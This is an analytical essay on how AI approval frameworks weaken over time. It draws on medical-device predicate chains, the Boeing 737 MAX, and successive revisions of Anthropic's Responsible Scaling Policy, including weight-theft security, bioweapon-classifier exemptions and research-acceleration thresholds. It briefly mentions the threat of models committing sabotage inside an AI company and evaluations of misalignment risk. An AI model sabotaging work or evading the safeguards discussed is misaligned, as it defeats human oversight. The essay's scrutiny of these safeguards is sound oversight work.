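Real updates would include improvements, so a steady 5 percent decline is pessimistic. But an assistant can improve on average while getting worse for one group of employees, so the comparison should cover groups as well as the total. Fibresolve's protocol compared the updated device's subgroup results with the prior version's. If its makers do the same for every later update, a subgroup's results could get slightly worse each time, because the fixed targets limit decline only in the overall figures. The FDA's alarm example avoids this problem for the measure it covers, because it compares every retrained version with the original device.

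### Medical devices cleared by similarity

Nearly all medical devices in the United States reach the market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one, the predicate. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with a still earlier device, so a chain of comparisons can go back decades without any device in it having had a full review. The EU Code's rule for "similarly safe or safer" models is stricter in this respect, because it requires the older model to have been through a full assessment.

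Surgical meshes show how little public evidence there can be for the devices at the start of a chain. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 11 meshes that had each led to more than 100 later devices. Two had been on sale since before 1976, and the FDA's website had no information about their safety or effectiveness. Six lacked the summary that the law requires. The summaries for the other three mentioned some laboratory testing without details and included no clinical data. The FDA may have more evidence in its files that doctors and patients cannot see.

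Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, studied 156 devices that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the FDA's most serious recall category, for faults with a high probability of causing serious harm or death. The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of these, or 44 percent, relied on a predicate that had itself had a Class I recall, which the rules allow.

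That figure alone doesn't show that recalled predicates are dangerous, because the study started from devices that had failed. So the researchers also compared devices whose predicates had a Class I recall with matched devices whose predicates did not. Devices in the first group were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall later (95 percent confidence interval, 3.59 to 11.40).

A ratio this large is hard to attribute to chance, but it doesn't prove that a flaw passed down the chain. Some kinds of device, such as pumps that keep patients alive, may be more likely to fail dangerously whatever their predicate, and matching may not remove all such differences. The absolute risk also matters. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026) found in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* that 11 of 3,194 devices in that field, or 0.3 percent, had a Class I recall. If that were the ordinary risk,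 a risk 6.4 times as high would be about 2 percent.

Everhart, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, found a similar pattern among recalls of all kinds. As MedTech Dive reported, devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 81 percent more likely than average to be recalled. Devices with older predicates were less likely to be recalled. An old predicate may be safer to compare against because people have had more time to discover its faults. The length of a chain therefore probably matters less than what the manufacturer and regulator know about each link.

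With AI devices, the predicate may not have used the same technology or done the same job. Muehlematter and colleagues (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, traced the predicates of AI devices cleared from 2019 to 2021. More than a third originated from devices without AI in the first generation. The AI's task also changed often along the chain, especially in radiology. For example, a program that measures an organ might serve as the predicate for one that marks suspicious areas in it, which might then serve as the predicate for one that decides which scans a doctor reads first. Each step looks small, but a mistake by the last program can delay treatment, which a wrong measurement usually would not.

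Muehlematter and colleagues found only a few recalls that might have affected the AI components. This is somewhat reassuring, but the devices were new at the time and recalls are a poor measure of gradual decline. AI devices are also still being cleared on the basis of predicates without AI. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found 50 such predicates among the 141 different ones used for AI devices cleared in 2024.

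As a safeguard, Congress requires a manufacturer that uses a device with a change plan as a predicate to compare its own product with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. This version is the reviewed baseline in the example above. But once the FDA clears a later version that includes those changes, that version can also serve as a predicate. In its guidance, the FDA says it doesn't intend to re-examine whether changes made under the plan were adequate. The baseline can therefore shift to a later version without a new review of all the updates in it.

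Supporters of 510(k) can point out that premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route, has not produced fewer recalls. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) studied 28,556 devices. At any given time after reaching the market, a device that had gone through premarket approval was about 2.7 times as likely to be recalled as one cleared through 510(k). For high-risk recalls, the ratio was 7.3. The comparison is unfair to premarket approval, which is meant for the riskiest devices, such as many implants. But it does show that 510(k) devices as a group are not unusually prone to recall, even though they account for 97 percent of recalled devices.

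Even a full review may predict failures poorly. Maryam Mooghali and colleagues studied 193 high-risk medical devices that had gone through premarket approval. Most features of the devices, their supporting studies and the review had no significant association with later recalls, according to RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*. The researchers concluded that monitoring after approval was essential.

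The other argument for comparing a device with a predicate is speed. AI devices cleared through 510(k) in 2024 took a median of 151 days, compared with 372 days for new kinds of device without a predicate. If every improved thermometer or scanner needed a full review, patients would wait longer for improvements and reviewers would have less time for unfamiliar devices.

A reasonable reform would keep the procedure but restrict the choice of predicate. The FDA could require a manufacturer that relied on a recalled device to show that its own product does not have the same fault. For AI, it could also require the predicate to perform the same task. An employer should apply the same rule when a vendor says a new tool is "like the one you approved last year".

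### The Boeing 737 MAX

When aircraft manufacturers modify a certified aircraft, they can also build on the earlier approval by applying to amend its type certificate. The regulator then concentrates on what has changed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first 737 in 1967 and approved the 737 MAX 8 as an amendment to that certificate in 2017. An amended design must generally meet current safety rules, but parts that the change does not affect can stay under older ones. There is also an exception where meeting the current rules would be impractical.

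The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. MCAS read the aircraft's angle from a single sensor. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a false reading made the software push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

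Indonesia's accident investigators listed MCAS's reliance on one sensor and its absence from the pilots' manuals and training among the causes of the first crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond quickly and correctly, without adequately considering how many other alarms they would face at once.

MCAS had also changed during development. Boeing first designed it for rare manoeuvres at high speed and let it move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. It later extended the software to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function in the documents it submitted, and that the FAA had not known enough about how MCAS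 worked.

Boeing had a commercial reason to present the MAX as a small change, because airlines wanted to avoid expensive simulator training for pilots who already flew the 737. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived an FAA group about how MCAS worked. That group decided what training pilots would need. A rule about material changes is weak if only the applicant knows how much has changed and the applicant benefits from calling the change small.

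It is less clear that the amended certificate was to blame. A special committee that advised the US transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that treating the MAX as a new type would not necessarily have made it safer. That is plausible, because the same engineers could have made the same assumption about pilots in a new application. Amendments also have safety benefits, because they keep parts that have proved reliable over millions of flights and let pilots rely on much of what they already know. Airbus certified its A320neo, another older design with new engines, as a version of an existing type, so an amended certificate alone does not explain the crashes.

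The joint review recommended that regulators examine each change for its effect on the whole aircraft, including the crew. An approved meeting assistant needs the same kind of review when a vendor connects it to email. Reviewers who test only the new connection might find that it sends every message correctly. They would miss that a transcription error, which used to stay in the minutes until somebody corrected it, can now reach a customer within seconds.

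## Keeping the framework from weakening

An organisation has to change its rules for approving AI systems over time, because nobody who writes a framework can foresee every tool or model it will cover. But an amendment that corrects a mistake can look much like one that removes an inconvenient safeguard, and a series of small changes, each with a decent reason, can leave a framework that protects nobody. This gradual loss of protection, or *erosion*, can happen without bad intentions.

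### Four forms of erosion

Weakening is easiest to see when it happens through amendments. Suppose a works council first receives the fact sheet for every AI tool, then agrees to receive only those for yellow and red tools, and later only those for red ones. An outsider who has the dates can check whether the changes keep loosening the rules, and whether each came just before a decision that the old rule would have made harder.

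Keeping a framework from weakening requires a complete record of changes to it. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for its next safety level by the time it had models at the current one. It explained in the changelog, now part of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into discrete levels. The shorter summary on Anthropic's public log mentions a new commitment from the same update but not the dropped one.

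Exceptions reduce the number of cases a rule covers while leaving the rule in place. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a large one. Anthropic runs classifiers that should stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It first deployed models with this safeguard in May 2025, but the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. The company disclosed this in its August 2026 Risk Report. Since 2024, the policy had allowed different safeguards for internal use and for sufficiently trusted users, so the text alone did not show which traffic went unfiltered. A published list of exceptions, with a start date, an end date and a responsible person for each, is a sign that a framework is holding up. Provisional use of a workplace tool with no end date also belongs on that list.

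A framework can also weaken without any change to its text if reviewers interpret it more leniently over time. For example, it might require a full review for tools that "monitor performance". In the first year, reviewers might apply this to any tool that logs response times, but by the third year only to tools that rank employees. An outsider could notice that similar evidence now leads to a milder verdict, but only if the organisation publishes the evidence along with the verdicts.

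Finally, approval can become routine, so that reviewers complete every step without expecting to find problems. Outsiders can count how often reviewers refuse a system, attach conditions or ask for more evidence. An unbroken run of approvals is only weak evidence that review has become routine, because applicants also learn what reviewers will accept. Outsiders can learn more from what happens after someone criticises an approval.

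METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument, in its February 2026 report, that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, which does not mean that METR thought the risk was high. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it expected Anthropic to update the public report to reflect changes the two had discussed. The criticism therefore seems to have had some effect on the argument, but by then customers had been using the model for about three months.

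### Late tests and a longer interval

In October 2024, a year after the first version of its policy took effect, Anthropic published a review of its own compliance and listed four shortcomings. Some tests omitted basic techniques, and the latest round finished three days after the three-month interval ended. The company had also replaced some placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests without amending the policy, although one reading of the policy required an amendment. Its tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin mentioned in the policy, which was meant to leave room for a sixfold increase in scale before a model became dangerous.

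Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk and said the extra three days had produced better tests. A three-day delay in three months is trivial, and outsiders would probably never have heard of it if the company had not disclosed it.

The company's response matters more than the breaches. For the missing techniques, it changed its practice and began tracking such gaps. In the other three cases, it changed the rule. It extended the interval to six months, removed the ambiguity about placeholder tasks, and replaced the sixfold margin with a more general requirement because nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. It concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed to track compliance better.

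Each change has a sensible reason, but the longer interval between scheduled tests can delay the detection of a dangerous ability. If the ability appears at a random moment between tests, the average wait until the next one rises from six weeks to three months. A fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training scale that also counts better algorithms, still triggered a test sooner. An organisation that moves every deadline it misses will soon have a perfect compliance record, so outsiders should read such a record together with the list of amendments.

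### A narrower security standard

The next important change concerned the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard applied to models that could significantly help people make chemical or biological weapons. It excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working under a government's influence. On 14 May 2025 the company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so the standard no longer required protection against, for example, a skilled engineer who wanted to sell the weights for personal gain.

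Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic called the amendment a minor revision to a footnote. It argued that the danger of such a model lay in large numbers of people using it without safeguards, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. Because only a few employees might be able to steal the weights, it thought they added little to the risk. On the separate danger of AI automating research, it worried mainly about models committing sabotage inside the company, which does not require theft.

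This is plausible, but a single thief could post the weights online, giving many people the model without safeguards. The argument therefore works only if theft is unlikely or a thief would be unlikely to publish the weights, and the small number of employees capable of theft does not establish either. Anthropic might also have reasonably decided that no company could defend itself against its own best engineers without unacceptable trade-offs, but that would be an argument about feasibility, not about whether the threat matters.

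### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, is the most disputed revision. Besides dropping the commitment to pause, Anthropic moved a demanding security level, meant to stop government-backed thieves, from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry. It also stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead. GovAI points out that Anthropic removed references to nuclear and radiological weapons and to cyber operations without explanation. In an August commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi, who follows the company closely, still found it odd to leave cyber risks out of the core threats.

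Under Anthropic's old policy, a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher would have crossed a threshold, and the company would have had to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Two weeks after Anthropic hesitantly found that Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, version 3.0 of the policy replaced it with a much higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic no longer commits to producing an affirmative case; it only recommends that the whole industry make a "strong argument." The new Risk Reports cover part of what an affirmative case would have covered.

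Besides Anthropic's argument about less careful rivals, GovAI reports that incentives inside the company were a second reason for the new version. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it. A strict rule can therefore make the evidence it depends on less reliable.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, defends it on similar grounds. He says the old policy worked when it set a difficult but achievable goal, as when it pushed many departments to cooperate on making models harder to jailbreak. But he thinks no one can currently achieve the highest level of security, and that a binding promise made with too little information can later force a company into a bad decision. He acknowledges that moving away from the implied commitment to pause is the biggest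 change in the new version, but says a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies, which he had hoped would lead to regulation.

### Escape clauses

The old commitment was also weaker than many people thought. According to GovAI, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version was broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to make a serious case to the US government for regulation.

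OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a similar clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

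Including a clause like this is more honest than making a promise that the company would abandon under pressure, and a public acknowledgement lets outsiders know that the company has used it. But OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions hold, and the least careful developer can trigger the clause at every company that has one. Each company can then argue correctly that it alone adds little to the danger, even if five companies that reason this way add a lot together.

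### The case against version 3.0, and GovAI's view

Critics mostly accept that Anthropic's old policy could not work. Oliver Habryka, one of the sharpest, calls it "obviously unworkable" and thinks the company was right to abandon it. But thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that he thinks the company should answer for breaking a promise it benefited from. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had dismissed a critic who doubted that the policy made clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger now says he meant that the conditions for pausing were clear, not that they would never change.

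Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so revising it broke no rule. But people who had relied on the promise, for instance in deciding whether to work for the company or support it, had no way to protect themselves. thezvi argues that the change makes future trust harder, both between companies and with governments, and that Anthropic can now be the first to reach a dangerous threshold, whereas the 2024 clause applied only if someone else had reached it first. thezvi also credits the company for announcing the change before a particular release forced it to.

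Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) partly addresses the complaint about going first. The company promises to delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model that can dramatically speed up research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Such evidence would be hard to get about rivals who keep their best models secret, so the promise may never apply.

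GovAI's assessment is mixed. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote it, first reacted negatively, mainly because they thought dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after a closer look. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they consider an honest policy better than one the company would not follow. They welcome the Risk Reports, especially for covering internal models, and the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals that do not bind the company. They still worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency, and that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". They suggest modest promises Anthropic could have made on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

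The dispute is partly about what a commitment is for. Karnofsky has a good case for achievable goals if the purpose is to make a company work hard on safeguards. But outsiders who want to rely on the company get little more than a forecast from a document it can rewrite before it has to keep its promise. thezvi promised to admit error publicly if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real expense. The pause in general releases that Eadicicco reported on 30 November may become such a pause, but it is only days old, and nobody outside Anthropic could have counted on it in advance.

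### The Trust's new powers and a moving threshold

Some later changes tightened the policy. Under version 3.0, Anthropic only had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust about its choice of outside reviewers. Version 3.2, of 29 April 2026, gave the Trust the power to approve those reviewers and to demand a review, and it requires the company to brief the Trust regularly. These powers affect who checks the company's reasoning, but they don't let the Trust block a model or an amendment. Writing before the powers took effect, thezvi saw little reason to have much confidence in the Trust, given its composition and the company's past actions.

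Other changes loosened Anthropic's commitments. Under version 3.0, all staff with regular clearance received the unredacted Risk Reports. Anthropic now promises them to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions, citing the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. In version 3.0, it also promised comments from "separate internal reviewers", but in version 3.4 it promises only to ask for internal feedback. The changelog mentions a change in how the company uses such feedback, but not that the reviewers no longer have to be separate.

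The threshold for automated research shows how hard it can be to tell whether a revision clarifies a definition or loosens it. Anthropic revised the threshold twice in less than five months. In April it explained that "doubling the rate of progress" referred to what AI systems can do, not to researchers' productivity. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI only made up for a slowdown from other causes. Suppose the pace of progress would have halved without AI tools, but the tools kept it steady. They doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but that does not count under the July wording. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend gives little cause to expect the runaway acceleration the threshold is meant to detect.

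The July wording took effect on the 8th, and the next Risk Report covered the company's models as of the 15th. In that report, Anthropic concluded that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated an implied factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version, 1.5 percent below the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it in July. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) gave a personal reading of METR's later evidence in November, concluding that Anthropic had crossed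 it by then.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. This counts against the suspicion that it had been defining the threshold to avoid meeting it, because once a model crosses the threshold, the company must obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report. But that duty may not apply yet, because a day earlier the company had written in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold.

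Outsiders can't check how strictly Anthropic reads its own rule because they lack the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. The company said the information could help other developers move faster, which is a respectable reason for withholding it.

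### Telling a correction from erosion

Five questions help to judge an amendment:

- Was a decision pending that the amended rule would govern?
- Did the change loosen the rule?
- Who approved it, and did they stand to gain from the decision?
- Did the organisation publish a reason that others can check?
- Would an earlier decision, or the pending one, have come out differently under the other version?

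A company that releases models every few weeks always has some decision pending, so the first question has to be whether one is pending under the particular rule being changed. The second question, whether the amendment tightens or loosens the rule, can be hard to answer when it does both. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. It lowered the required harm from "far beyond" the COVID-19 pandemic to comparable or worse, but a model now has to replace scarce experts, whereas before it had to help a team significantly. Whether the new threshold is stricter depends on which condition a model meets first.

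The table applies the questions to two amendments that clearly loosened a rule.

| | October 2024: six months between tests | May 2025: more insiders excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant decision pending? | An upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out a week later, but the interval probably had little bearing on it | Yes, the release of Opus 4 under this standard |
| Looser? | Yes | Yes |
| Who approved it? | The Board, after consulting the Trust | The Board, after consulting the Trust |
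| Reason published? | Yes, with an admission of the missed deadline | Yes, but it leaves out a thief who publishes the weights |
| Different outcome? | The late tests would have been on time; probably no release would have changed | Possibly, if Anthropic did not meet the earlier wording |

The longer interval looks like a correction, because Anthropic had tried the rule for a year, described what went wrong and replaced it with something its teams could follow. It is still unclear whether the tests became more thorough in return. The company could show this by publishing how much time and effort each round took.

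The May 2025 amendment is harder to defend, but it is not necessarily erosion. The company may have met the old standard comfortably and only wanted clearer wording. It could have removed most of the suspicion by stating whether its security already covered the insiders it was about to exclude. Any organisation that has to amend a rule shortly before using it should say publicly whether it already met the old version.

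### Protections and their costs

**Notice.** An organisation can announce an amendment some weeks before it takes effect. With 30 days' notice, the wording that Anthropic published on 14 May 2025 would have taken effect on 13 June, three weeks after the company released Opus 4. Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard, postpone the release or explain an exception. Notice also delays urgent improvements, so it should apply only to amendments that loosen a rule, including those that tighten others. Anthropic promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect, which can mean no notice. No AI company seems to have tried giving outsiders a fixed notice period, so it isn't known how well this would work.

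**Published comparisons.** A *redline* marks every change in wording between two versions of a document and takes almost no effort to produce. Anthropic has published one with each small revision of its framework since May 2025, but its log lists none for version 3.0, the revision readers most needed help with. That version was a complete rewrite, so a redline would mark nearly all of the text. A table showing whether each old commitment was kept, changed or dropped would be more useful.

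Some evidence suggests that such scrutiny works. After readers pointed out two unclear passages in version 3.0, Anthropic clarified both within six weeks. Zinner compared three versions of one paragraph in the company's share filing and noticed that Anthropic had removed its statement that none of its current models exceeded the research threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement of the new finding in the company's newsroom. But comparing versions only helps people see a change, and they may have no power to stop it.

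One safeguard is to require approval for changes to the framework from a body that does not gain from release. A works council has this power over a framework works agreement. At Anthropic, the Board must consult the Trust, whose members are meant to have no financial stake in the company, before approving a change, but the Board can overrule the Trust's advice. Giving the Trust a veto over amendments that loosen the framework would be a stronger protection. But part-time trustees would have to understand technical changes well enough to judge them, and might block a good correction out of caution.

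The Trust's power over reviewers is too new to assess, and it matters only if reviewers can publish what they find. Publication terms have varied. Anthropic could veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redact any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but they had seen only the internal report. Amodei has since committed Anthropic to evaluators who work inside the company with access much like an employee's. These evaluators can see more, but METR's November assessment shows that better access may also mean more redactions.

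**Expiry dates.** Somebody has to defend a rule or exception again if it lapses on a fixed day. If every exemption from the biological weapons classifiers had expired after 90 days, someone at Anthropic would have had to look at the contractors' traffic by August 2025 instead of the following April, provided that anyone had recorded the exemption. The ordinary rule should return when an exception lapses, but a safeguard that reaches its date should stay in force until the organisation replaces it. Otherwise, a busy management could weaken the framework by doing nothing. Renewals also take time and can become routine.

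Anthropic sets dates for its safety goals, though not for the rules of its policy. By 1 January 2027, it aimed to have an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all its bug bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September. It keeps the original wording and target date online, so readers can see that it did not quietly lower the goal. The company judged its own success, and one goal met early is weak evidence, but a dated public target is at least easy to check.

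An organisation can pick some fast-route cases at random and review them in full. This is the most direct defence against routine approval, because it also finds problems that the fast route was not designed to detect. In an invented example, a company approves 200 tools a year by the fast route, 5 percent of them are harmful, and a full review catches 90 percent of harmful tools. Each random review then has a 4.5 percent chance of finding a harmful tool. Twenty reviews have about a 60 percent chance of finding at least one, and fifty have about a 90 percent chance. At 60 extra hours per review, twenty reviews would take 1,200 hours and fifty would take 3,000.

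If twenty reviews find nothing, the share of harmful tools could still plausibly be as high as 15 percent, so a small sample can reveal a problem but gives little assurance that there is none. Sampling also discourages employers from grading tools too optimistically, because they do not know which ones reviewers will check. A company that releases only a few frontier models has too few cases to sample, but it could sample individual decisions, such as exemptions for trusted users. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. Anthropic says this review does not cover substantive outcomes, so it might reveal that a test was late but not that it was weak.

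Employees are often the only people who know that a test never took place or that reviewers now read a term differently. Anthropic's anonymous reporting channel has more than one recipient, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If a report concerns that officer, at least one recipient must be a Board member. The company promises to investigate reports and protect people from retaliation, and it does not use contracts to stop former employees from raising safety concerns. In March 2026 it published a procedure for informal questions, which may suit someone who is unsure whether a rule has been broken.

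These channels take up investigators' time, and some reports will be mistaken. Limiting the unredacted Risk Reports to a smaller group weakens the channels somewhat, because fewer employees can see the evidence. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the channels work. The Board receives a quarterly update on reports, but under the policy the company "may" tell the public about a confirmed breach that affects safety and is not required to. If Anthropic published how many reports it received and confirmed each year, outsiders could see whether employees use the channel, although a low number might mean either that staff found few breaches or that they were afraid to report them.
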